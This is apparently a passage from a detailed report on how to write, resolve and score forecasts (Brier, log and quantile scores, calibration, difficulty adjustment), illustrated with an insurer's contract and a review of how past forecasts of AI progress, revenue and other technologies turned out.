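Late rulings distort a record in the opposite direction, because a question that asks whether something will happen within three years can resolve yes at any time but can resolve no only at the end. Suppose a provider gives 30% to each of 100 such events, and 30 of them happen, ten in each year. After one year, ten questions have resolved, all of them yes, and the provider's forecasts look far too low. A rival who had said 90% every time would look more accurate. By the end of the third year, the other 70 questions have resolved no, and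 the first provider's forecasts match how often the events happened.

The same effect appears in a numerical question about LiveCodeBench Pro. Within weeks of the survey, GPT-5.2's score showed that the median expert's forecast for 2026 was too low, but a forecast of 90% could not be proved too high until the end of the year. Early scoreboards of AI forecasts therefore contain too many underestimates. A client should compare providers only on questions whose original deadlines have passed, including those that resolved early. The client should also ask for a list of annulled questions with the last forecast on each.

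### Terms for the contract

The insurer's original criteria allow the provider to annul the METR question if METR stops publishing. This gives the provider a way out of a forecast that is going badly. Better terms for this question would be:

- The question uses the version of METR's tests in force on the day of signing. If METR replaces that version, or declares it unreliable at 40 hours, the newest version counts, and the provider makes a new forecast within a month. The record keeps both forecasts.
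- If METR stops publishing after June 2027, the highest figure it had published by then counts. If it stops earlier, the arbiter annuls the question.
- Only figures that METR has published by 31 December 2027 count. If METR corrects one of them by 31 March 2028, the corrected figure counts, and later corrections change nothing.
- An arbiter who has made no forecast on the question rules by 15 April 2028, for a fee that does not depend on the answer. The client and the provider have two weeks to appeal to a second arbiter, whom they chose when they signed.
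- The provider lists every annulled question in its record, with the reason and its last forecast.

The term about test versions is the hardest to get right. Freezing the test preserves the meaning of the threshold, but the test may be too easy by the deadline. Switching to a new version that can measure stronger models changes what the threshold means. If the contract is large enough, the insurer can ask two questions, one for each version. The date for corrections is also a compromise, because a longer wait would catch more errors but delay the insurer's final answer. Three months would have been ample for METR's mistake over Claude Opus 4.6, which METR fixed 11 days after adding the model to its page.

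## How forecasts are scored

Once an arbiter has ruled on a question, the client can compare the provider's probability with what happened. A single outcome proves little, so scores are averages over many questions. In an invented example, the insurer's provider made forty yes/no forecasts, ten each at 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The number of events that happened in each group was 2, 4, 7 and 9, respectively.

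### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An event the provider put at 10% adds 0.81 if it happens (0.9 × 0.9) and 0.01 if it doesn't, so the 10% group adds 2 × 0.81 + 8 × 0.01 = 1.70. The other groups add 2.50, 2.20 and 0.90, which brings the total to 7.30. Dividing by the forty forecasts gives a Brier score of 0.1825. Perfect foresight would score 0, and saying 50% every time would score 0.25. Glenn Brier's original 1950 formula adds the squared differences for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles the result, so a client comparing two providers should check that both use the same version.

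The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Some platforms leave this number negative, but without the minus sign it works as a penalty, like the Brier score. A forecaster who gave 100% to what happened gets 0, one who gave 50% gets 0.69, and one who gave 10% gets 2.30. Every further tenfold cut in the probability adds 2.30. The provider's average over the forty forecasts is 0.55, compared with 0.69 for saying 50% every time.

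### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Suppose the provider believes an event has a 30% chance of happening. The table gives the average penalty it should expect for four possible forecasts. The last column uses a simpler rule, the gap between probability and outcome without squaring.

| Stated probability | Brier score | Log score | Plain gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |
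| 10% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 30% (honest) | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Under the Brier and log scores, a provider expects the lowest penalty when it reports the probability it believes. If the penalty is just the gap between the forecast and the outcome, the provider can do best by saying 0%, even when it believes there is a risk.

Under both scores, forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by stating the probability they believe, whatever it is. If a forecaster believes p and states x, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (x − p)². The forecaster cannot change the first part, which is 0.21 for a belief of 30%, and the second part is zero only when x equals p. With the log score, a small increase in x lowers one part of the expected penalty at a rate of p/x and raises the other at a rate of (1 − p)/(1 − x). If the forecaster believes 30% but states 10%, those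 rates are 3 and 0.78, so a higher answer would be better. The two rates are equal only when x equals p.

Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Well-meant changes can remove that property. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) describes an American flu-forecasting challenge that for years gave credit for probability placed near the true figure as well as on it. The organisers wanted to reward accuracy that mattered in practice, but this meant the rule was no longer proper.

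Prizes can have the same effect. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen argued that Metaculus tournaments encouraged people to distort their probabilities, because only the top few places earned money and a bold guess was more likely to reach them. Since March 2024, Metaculus has shared the prize pool according to the square of each entrant's total score, a method its *Scores FAQ* describes as essentially proper if a tournament has enough independent questions. A client who wants to pay for accuracy should therefore base the bonus on the average score, not on which provider comes first.

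### What a confident miss costs

One of the ten events that the provider put at 90% did not happen. If the provider had given that event a higher probability and left the other 39 forecasts alone, the two scores would have changed by very different amounts.

| Stated probability | Brier penalty for the miss | Log penalty for the miss | Average log score over all forty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.55 |
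| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite | infinite |

The Brier penalty for one forecast cannot exceed 1, so the provider's average rises only from 0.1825 to about 0.187, whether it said 99% or 100%. The log penalty has no upper limit, and if the event does happen, raising the forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by only 0.009.

Real forecasts do sometimes receive an infinite penalty under the log score, which happens only when a forecaster gives 0% to something that occurs. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares four sets of day-ahead forecasts of solar flares from 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had an infinite average log score, yet their Brier score of 0.184 was better than Trinity College Dublin's 0.193.

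Which score is fairer depends on how much small probabilities matter to the client. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, thought it unacceptable to treat a mistaken 0% as "an unforgivable sin". Metaculus chose the log score because it wants to forecast consequential events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%. It avoids infinite penalties by accepting only answers between 0.1% and 99.9%. A company that insures against rare disasters needs to know whether a risk is 1% or 0.1%, so it should use the log score. The software contract depends on whether a probability is above or below 35%, so the Brier score is adequate.

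### The calibration table

A calibration table compares each stated probability with how often the events happened.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Error in the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10 | 2 | 20% | 10 points too low |
| 30% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 10 points too low |
| 60% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 10 points too low |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 90% | none |

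The provider's probabilities were too low in three of the four groups. This suggests that it generally underestimates, whereas an overconfident provider would state small probabilities that are too low and large ones that are too high. The difference matters to the insurer because the reopening clause pays for itself only if the probability is above 35%. A forecast of 30% is a reason not to buy the clause, but events that this provider put at 30% happened 40% of the time. However, with only ten forecasts in a group, a single event moves the observed frequency by 10 points, so the insurer should ask the provider about the pattern before correcting for it.

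Real providers use many different probabilities, so somebody has to decide how to group them. If a provider made ten forecasts at 40%, of which two came true, and ten at 60%, of which eight did, each group would be wrong by 20 points. In a single group labelled "40–60%", the average forecast would be 50% and half the events would have happened, so the provider would look perfectly calibrated. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend a method that doesn't let the analyst choose the groups. It merges neighbouring probabilities only where events with higher forecasts would otherwise have happened less often than events with lower ones. It would keep these two groups separate and leave the four groups in the table unchanged.

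### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score mixes several things that a client may want to see separately. For the forty forecasts it splits into three parts.

- **Miscalibration** is the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency. The gap is 0.1 in three groups and zero in the fourth, which gives 0.0075.
- **Discrimination** measures how far the groups' frequencies lie from the overall frequency. Overall, 22 of the 40 events happened, or 55%. The four groups differ from that by 35, 15, 15 and 35 points, and the squares average 0.0725.
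- **Uncertainty** is the difficulty of the set itself. It equals the Brier score of someone who says 55% every time, 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, and it is greatest when half the events happen.

Discrimination lowers the score, so the Brier score is 0.0075 − 0.0725 + 0.2475 = 0.1825. The provider's skill is the share of the uncertainty that its forecasts removed, which is 1 − 0.1825/0.2475, or about 26%. This test is slightly strict because nobody could have known beforehand that the overall frequency would be 55%.

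The person who says 55% every time has a miscalibration of zero, which is better than the provider's, but also has zero discrimination, so their forecasts are no use to the insurer. Good calibration alone is therefore not enough reason for a client to buy forecasts.

Calibration is also easier to add later than discrimination. If the insurer learned from a long record to read this provider's 10%, 30% and 60% as 20%, 40% and 70%, the Brier score would fall to 0.175. No such adjustment can add discrimination. In the solar flare comparison, Trinity's forecasts had much worse miscalibration than the Korean agency's (0.034 against 0.007) but better discrimination (0.052 against 0.035). With miscalibration removed, Trinity would have scored 0.159 and the Korean agency 0.177, reversing their order. These scores are the best a correction could achieve, because they are calculated with hindsight.

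A good Brier score can also mislead until someone makes the correction. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that an overconfident forecaster can still score well by separating likely events from unlikely ones, but that anyone weighing a probability against costs needs the probability to be right. A forecaster who says 1% and 99% when the true chances are 10% and 90% would have a Brier score of about 0.10, far better than the provider's, but the events forecast at 1% would happen ten times as often as a client had planned for.

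### Forecasts of quantities

The insurer also asked what percentage of the changes to its claims software an AI system will write. The provider might answer with an 80% interval, a range with a 10% chance that the result falls below it and a 10% chance that it falls above. Over 20 such questions, about 16 results should fall inside their intervals. If only 12 do, the intervals are too narrow and the provider is overconfident. If all 20 do, the intervals are probably too wide. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of disease forecasting, applies the same test across locations, counting how many had results inside the forecast range on each date.

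Coverage is easy to manipulate. A provider could achieve exactly 80% by giving absurdly wide intervals on 16 questions and absurdly narrow ones on four. The quantile score, or pinball score, prevents this by penalising width as well as misses. For a figure that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of being high enough, the penalty is 0.9 for each point by which the result exceeds it and 0.1 for each point by which the result falls short. Forecasters again get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If the figure is right, raising it by a point has a 90% chance of adding 0.1 to the penalty and a 10% chance of reducing it by 0.9, so the expected penalty does not fall. For the low figure the two penalties are reversed, and for the middle estimate both are 0.5.

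The table compares a cautious forecast with a bold one. Each entry is the average charge for the three figures, and lower is better.

| Low, middle and high figures | Score if the result is 38% | Score if the result is 45% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20%, 35%, 60% | 1.83 | 3.00 |
| 30%, 35%, 40% | 0.83 | 3.67 |

The bold forecaster wins if the result is inside the narrow interval and loses if it is five points outside.

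These penalties depend on how far the result was from the forecast. The log score for quantities, which Metaculus uses, depends only on how much probability the forecaster gave to the exact result. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of how many hospital beds a region will need, one centred on about 60 and the other on about 80 but more concentrated. If the region then needs 190, the first forecast gets the better log score, because it spread its probability more widely and so gave slightly more to 190. The second does better on a score based on distance. A hospital that prepared enough beds to leave only a 5% chance of needing more would have had 118 ready with the first forecast and 128 with the second, so the second was more useful.

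Scoring forecasts by their distance from the outcome causes problems when the quantities differ greatly in size. An error of 50 hours in a forecast of AI time horizons would outweigh ten errors of two hours combined, even if it were smaller as a proportion of the actual value. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) addresses this by using the ratio of each forecaster's error to the typical error on the same question.

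Coverage also doesn't show the direction of the misses. To check direction, the client notes where each result fell in the predicted distribution. If the forecasts are right, a tenth of the results should fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, a tenth in the next, and so on. Forecasts like LEAP's, which give three figures that divide the distribution into quarters, allow a rougher check. Out of twenty results, five should land in each quarter. If the counts from lowest to highest are 2, 3, 5 and 10, the provider has been underestimating, because ten of the twelve results outside the middle half were above it. Coverage alone would look almost right, since the middle half contains eight results and should contain ten.

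### Dates that have not arrived

The insurer's date question is when one of three firms will first offer a maintenance contract priced per accepted change. In this example, the provider gives a 20% chance that this happens by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2027 and 70% by the end of 2028. At the end of 2027, no firm has made such an offer, so there is no date to compare with the forecast.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) sets out a method for scoring a question that is still open at the cut-off. The insurer converts the forecast into a forecast of what an observer will have seen by then, and scores that in the usual way. Here an observer could have seen an offer in 2026 (20%), an offer in 2027 (30%) or no offer yet (50%). No offer had come, so the log penalty is 0.69. For the Brier score, the insurer can treat the forecast as two yes/no questions, whether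 an offer would come by the end of 2026 (20%) and whether one would come by the end of 2027 (50%). Both answers were "no", so the penalties are 0.04 and 0.25. This method is better than dropping the question, which would leave only the events that came early in the insurer's record. It is also better than pretending that the offer came on the last day of 2027, which would penalise a forecaster who had rightly expected a longer wait.

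A rival who also gave 20% and 50%, but expected the remaining offers in the 2050s, would get the same score for now. This is fair because nothing has happened yet to distinguish the two forecasts. The method requires the cut-off to be unrelated to the event. If the provider could close the record whenever rumours of an offer began, it could avoid counting outcomes that would worsen its score.

### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

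Providers rarely answer the same questions, and a low Brier score may only mean that the questions were easy. Someone who knows only that a type of event happens 5% of the time scores 0.0475 by saying 5% every time. If the events happen half the time, someone who knows only that rate scores 0.25 by saying 50% every time.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows how this distorts a mixed record of 50 rare events and 50 coin-flip questions. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but has no special knowledge of the coin-flip questions, and scores about 0.125 overall. Another has no special knowledge of the rare events but cuts the score on the coin-flip questions from 0.25 to 0.15, and scores about 0.10 overall. The second forecaster's lower score looks clearly better, but the first may be more useful to a client who fears rare events.

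The safest remedy is to compare forecasters only on questions that both answered. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested his AI forecasting system on ForecastBench questions and found that differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in scores. On the institute's 0–100 scale, his system scored 73.3 and Grok 4.20 scored 70.5. But Grok had answered only the first of two question sets, and Murphy's system scored higher on the second. On the shared set, the gap shrank from 2.8 points to 1.4, which is small enough to be due to chance.

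**Scores relative to other forecasters** extend this idea to a crowd. Metaculus' peer score is the average difference between a person's log score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. If three people say 40%, 60% and 80% and the event happens, their peer scores are about −55, +6 and +49. The scores on a question add up to zero, so a hard question does not lower everyone's score. But they depend on who else is forecasting, and +20 against casual users may take less skill than +5 against superforecasters. They also give people a reason to keep good evidence to themselves, as *challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* points out, because one forecaster can gain only if others lose. A provider that wants its forecasters to work as a team should not pay them based on these scores.

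**Adjusting for difficulty** makes it possible to compare forecasters who answered few or none of the same questions. For questions from prediction markets, the Forecasting Research Institute measures difficulty by the Brier penalty of the market price. It subtracts this from the forecaster's penalty, then adds back the average difficulty of all the questions. For example, if the market gave 80% to an event that didn't happen, its penalty is 0.64. A forecaster who gave 70% has a penalty of 0.49, which is 0.15 better than the market's. On an easier question, the market gave 10% and another forecaster gave 20% to an event that didn't happen. That forecaster's penalty is 0.04, which is 0.03 worse than the market's. The second forecaster therefore has a better raw score than the first but a worse adjusted score. For questions without a market price, the institute estimates difficulty from how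 all the entrants did.

Dominus reports that in the institute's simulations, this method recovered the true ranking of forecasters better than the alternatives. Its correlation with the true ranking was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for unadjusted Brier scores. Real comparisons can be less reliable. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, so the two could be compared only through a chain of models that had shared questions with each of them. Dominus also found that the average forecaster did better relative to the market when the market forecast was uncertain, so a set with many uncertain questions can make forecasters look better than they are, although the effect was almost absent for superforecasters.

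### The Brier Index

A squared probability is hard to explain to a board. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, therefore introduced the Brier Index, which the Forecasting Research Institute now uses for its main ranking:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

Perfect foresight scores 100%, and saying 50% every time scores 50%. The provider's score of 0.1825 becomes 57.3%, which means that it did as well as someone who gave 57.3% to every event that happened and 42.7% to every event that didn't. It doesn't mean that 57.3% of the provider's forecasts were right.

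Taking the square root means the index is not strictly proper, so forecasters can sometimes expect a better score by giving a probability they don't believe. The institute first described the index as strictly proper, then corrected this in March 2026 after two readers objected. For a single question, the index measures the plain gap between forecast and outcome, which rewards extreme answers. Over ten independent questions, the answers that score best are already very close to honest ones, and ForecastBench uses hundreds of questions.

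The choice of scale also affects how large a difference looks. In April 2026 the superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, a gap of 4.5 points. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, converted these figures back to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059 and described the AI system's error rate as about 50% larger. Both descriptions are correct, but the percentage makes the gap look larger.

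Index figures are also hard to compare over time. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts since 2024. Dominus traced the fall to the average difficulty that the institute adds back, which had risen by 37% as harder questions entered the pool. A client should compare two providers' figures only if they come from the same day.

### Which of several forecasts counts

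A provider that updates its forecasts gives many probabilities for each question, and its record depends on which ones it counts. Suppose a question is open for 100 days and resolves "yes". One provider says 40% for 90 days, then 95% for the last ten, after the news has made the answer fairly obvious. A rival says 60% for 90 days, then 90%. If only the final forecasts count, the first provider has the better Brier score, 0.0025 against 0.01 (lower is better). If the scores are averaged over all 100 days, the rival does better, with 0.145 against 0.324. The rival's clients had the better advice for the first 90 days.

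Metaculus averages scores over the life of a question for this reason. A forecast counts until the forecaster replaces it, and the days before the first forecast score zero, the same as a 50% forecast on the Metaculus baseline scale. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) instead compares each forecast with the crowd's median at the moment the forecast was made, so a late forecast earns credit only if it is more accurate than that median.

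When a question can end early, averaging scores only over the time it was open can reward a provider for overstating the event's probability. Suppose a two-year question asks about an event that the provider thinks has a 30% chance of happening, and that could happen only at the end of the first year. The first-year forecast makes up the whole score if the event happens but only half of it if it doesn't, so the provider gets its best expected Brier score by forecasting 46% in the first year. Metaculus removes this incentive by always averaging over the full planned period and scoring the days after an early resolution as zero.

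Metaculus admits that when scores are averaged over time, a forecaster with good judgement who forgets to update can score worse than one who follows the news every day. Averaging also gives every day the same weight, while a client may need the forecast on only one. The insurer has to sign in spring 2026, so it should score the provider's current probability on the day it signs, and use the average over time to judge whether later updates were worth paying for.

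## What scored forecasts of AI progress show

Few forecasts of AI progress are precise enough to score, but four collections are, and enough of their outcomes are known for a client to learn from them.

The oldest forecasts covered here come from a 111-question Metaculus tournament that the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) commissioned in 2019. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025 and the LEAP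 panel are more recent.

| Forecasts | Who took part | When they answered | How far ahead | How analysts checked them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus tournament | Metaculus users, 25 to 100 per question | From 2019 | Six months to over six years | Log score of the combined forecast when each question closed |
| XPT | 169 superforecasters and experts | June to October 2022 | Up to about three years, for the questions resolved so far | Accuracy compared with other participants, the public and simple baselines |
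| AI Digest survey | 421 people interested in AI | 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 | About a year | Median forecast against result, and how many 80% ranges contained the result |
| LEAP | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters, about 1,400 members of the public | Since June 2025 | Months to decades | Median forecast against result, for a few questions |

LEAP is too new to have an overall score. Many of its questions run to the end of 2026, 2030 or 2040, so only a few of its forecasts can be checked against results so far.

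### Benchmark forecasts made before 2025

Metaculus users did poorly in the tournament. Prieto used a version of the log score in which higher is better and spreading probability evenly over the whole permitted range scores zero. The combined forecasts averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. About 70% of the combined forecasts beat an even spread. The questions may have been unusually hard, or the forecasters may have paid less attention to them, although the tournament offered prizes. An earlier Metaculus series on AI, answered by top forecasters and AI safety experts, averaged 1.766 on 11 numerical questions. Those questions were different, so the higher score does not prove that the forecasters were better.

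Prieto also looked for bias by checking where each result fell in the predicted distribution. The crowd underestimated AI systems' benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of new research papers. These errors cancelled out, so he found no overall bias across the 69 questions. A client who saw only the overall result would have thought the forecasts needed no correction.

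The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a separate experiment on benchmark forecasts between 2021 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, AI systems scored at the far upper end of what forecasters had thought possible.

The XPT's participants made the same error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

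| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On four yes/no questions that all turned out "yes", the superforecasters' probabilities would give a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts' would give 0.58. Both are much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. However, the same general improvement in language models produced all four results, so they are weaker evidence than four misses on unrelated subjects would be.

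### Benchmark forecasts made since late 2024

The AI Digest recruited its respondents mainly through the social network X and its own newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. They also expected fast progress, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

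Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were more accurate than expected from the XPT's record. In the table, annualised revenue is the current rate of income extended to a full year.

| Measure | Starting figure in the survey | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
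| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call computers or technological change the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

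The last column should be close to 80% if respondents judged their own uncertainty well. This is roughly true for the benchmarks, but for revenue, too many respondents gave ranges that were too narrow or too low. (The OSWorld percentage probably refers to the lower score that Epoch AI first reported.)

The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) point out in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that this score, reported before 2025 began, was already above the median forecast for December 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. People who answered afterwards forecast too high a score, and combining their answers with the earlier low ones gave a median within one point of the result. The 24% also came from OpenAI's own tests,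 while the final 40.7% came from Epoch AI, whose best figure for o3 was only about 19%.

For Cybench, the respondents started from the survey's outdated best score of 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45%. They expected a gain of 27 points, which would have given 72% from the correct starting score, still 10 points below the actual score. Some respondents also thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny.

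The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the danger grades it gave its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act on its own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three grades rose. The forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% for each, mostly because of the 30% forecast. Many respondents rightly doubted that models could devise new kinds of weapon, but the criteria also counted useful help to someone with basic training, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 gave such help.

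LEAP's experts were much too cautious about the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), where GPT-5.2 reached their 2030 forecast within weeks. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's article, the four leading models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one of the 15 problems and together had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than the earlier models combined, so the advance was smaller than the jump in the best score suggests.

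Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and has been a LEAP panelist since August 2025, reports other LEAP results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

| Measure, end of 2026 | LEAP forecast | Todd's own forecast | Already reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | Below Todd's, for most panelists | 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 14% (median expert) | 23% | At least 33% |
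| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 6 hours | 3.1 hours in May |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion for the leading AI companies | $100 billion in July |

The largest miss was on FrontierMath. Todd expected a score of 97% in 2030, and AI systems had almost reached that more than three years early. He was optimistic by LEAP's standards, yet his forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than the median AI Digest respondent had expected a year earlier.

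Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI. But he chose which questions to review, and some of the forecasts were his own. He also wrote in October, when forecasts for the end of December could already have proved too low but not too high. He acknowledges that his own revenue forecast may still prove too high. The timing matters little for the two benchmarks, because a best score cannot fall and AI has already passed the forecasts by a wide margin.

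### The Millennium Prize Problems

Forecasters were even further off about unsolved mathematics. Todd reports a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054. In September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that estimate, an AI system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, and a computer checked every step of the proof.

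LEAP's experts were closer, though they answered an easier question. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly over about fifteen years, that is roughly 4% a year. The experts probably expected the yearly chance to rise over time, which would make the figure for 2026 lower.

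People who answered later did no better. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve one by December 2027. That summer, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance for 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten. That forecast adds 0.90 to a forecaster's Brier total, close to the maximum of 1. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to expect such a result. He predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

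These forecasts cannot be ranked together, because they have different deadlines and some count help from AI while others require AI to solve the problem. A strictly worded question might have excluded the September result, because the proof allowed an outside force to act on the fluid. But by 27 November, *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) could list the Navier–Stokes problem without that force among the problems resolved with substantial help from AI, along with the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem.

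Todd says he was wrong because, although he knew that AI was getting better at hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, he expected a larger gap between solving those and having new insights. The FrontierMath scores turned out to be a better guide to research mathematics in this case than he had assumed, though his worry about what benchmarks measure was reasonable.

### Revenue, use and public opinion

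Forecasts about AI in the wider economy err in both directions. Respondents to the AI Digest survey underestimated revenue more than anything else. This was partly because their starting figure of $4.7 billion was too low, as the survey had used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic together had an annualised revenue of about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold, to $30.4 billion. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

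Respondents may also have confused annualised revenue with the full-year total, which would be lower. Epoch AI doubts that this explains much. Of the 33 people who gave reasons, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two clearly referred to the full-year total.

AI use at work grew somewhat faster than LEAP panelists expected. According to Todd, most of them thought that people would use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The difference is only 1.7 percentage points, but it means use was over 40% higher than forecast. Most forecasters also expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd, who agreed with them, writes that they were right.

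The AI Digest's respondents, by contrast, overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Some of those with the highest forecasts thought job losses and fears about AI safety would lead more people to name it. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents simply chose a round number, so the error may be due more to how little thought they gave the question than to what they believed.

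For the insurer, a forecaster's record on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how well they can predict the price of a maintenance contract. Respondents to AI Digest's survey were nearly right about RE-Bench but wrong by a factor of two about revenue. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data on real-world effects, and recommends collecting more.

### Computing power, hydrogen and carbon capture

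Forecasters sometimes overestimate technological progress, as they did in the XPT for two ways of limiting climate change. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000, which are 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

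A plausible reason for the difference is that an AI company can raise a benchmark score by training a better model, while carbon capture requires someone to finance and build large plants. The XPT does not test that explanation. Even so, a client who commissions forecasts on several technologies should not raise them all just because people have underestimated AI.

Prieto warns against concluding from the Metaculus tournament that forecasters also overestimate the computing power behind AI. Some of the questions were about a ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and several of the top machines lacked the graphics chips used for AI. The questions about research papers have a similar weakness, because the number of papers that appear in six months depends partly on conference deadlines.

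Forecasting crowds are usually more accurate than this. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some high-stakes areas.

### Forecasts that were too fast

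Some forecasts have overestimated AI progress, even on benchmarks. The AI Digest's median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high. Respondents had argued that companies trained their models specifically to do well on this benchmark, and that scores rise quickly once a benchmark is half solved. Epoch AI thinks both arguments are sound and is puzzled that the score did not get closer to 90%.

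*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, made the same error. In it, AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, compared its numbers with what happened. They had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5%. Overall, they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 they raised this estimate to about 75%.

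That overall figure depends on how the authors combine their predictions. Averaging over categories gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. The result for METR's 80% time horizon also depends on which forecast they grade. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their model, but 0.66 times as fast as the curve they originally published, which contained an error. The authors graded their own predictions, though they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet.

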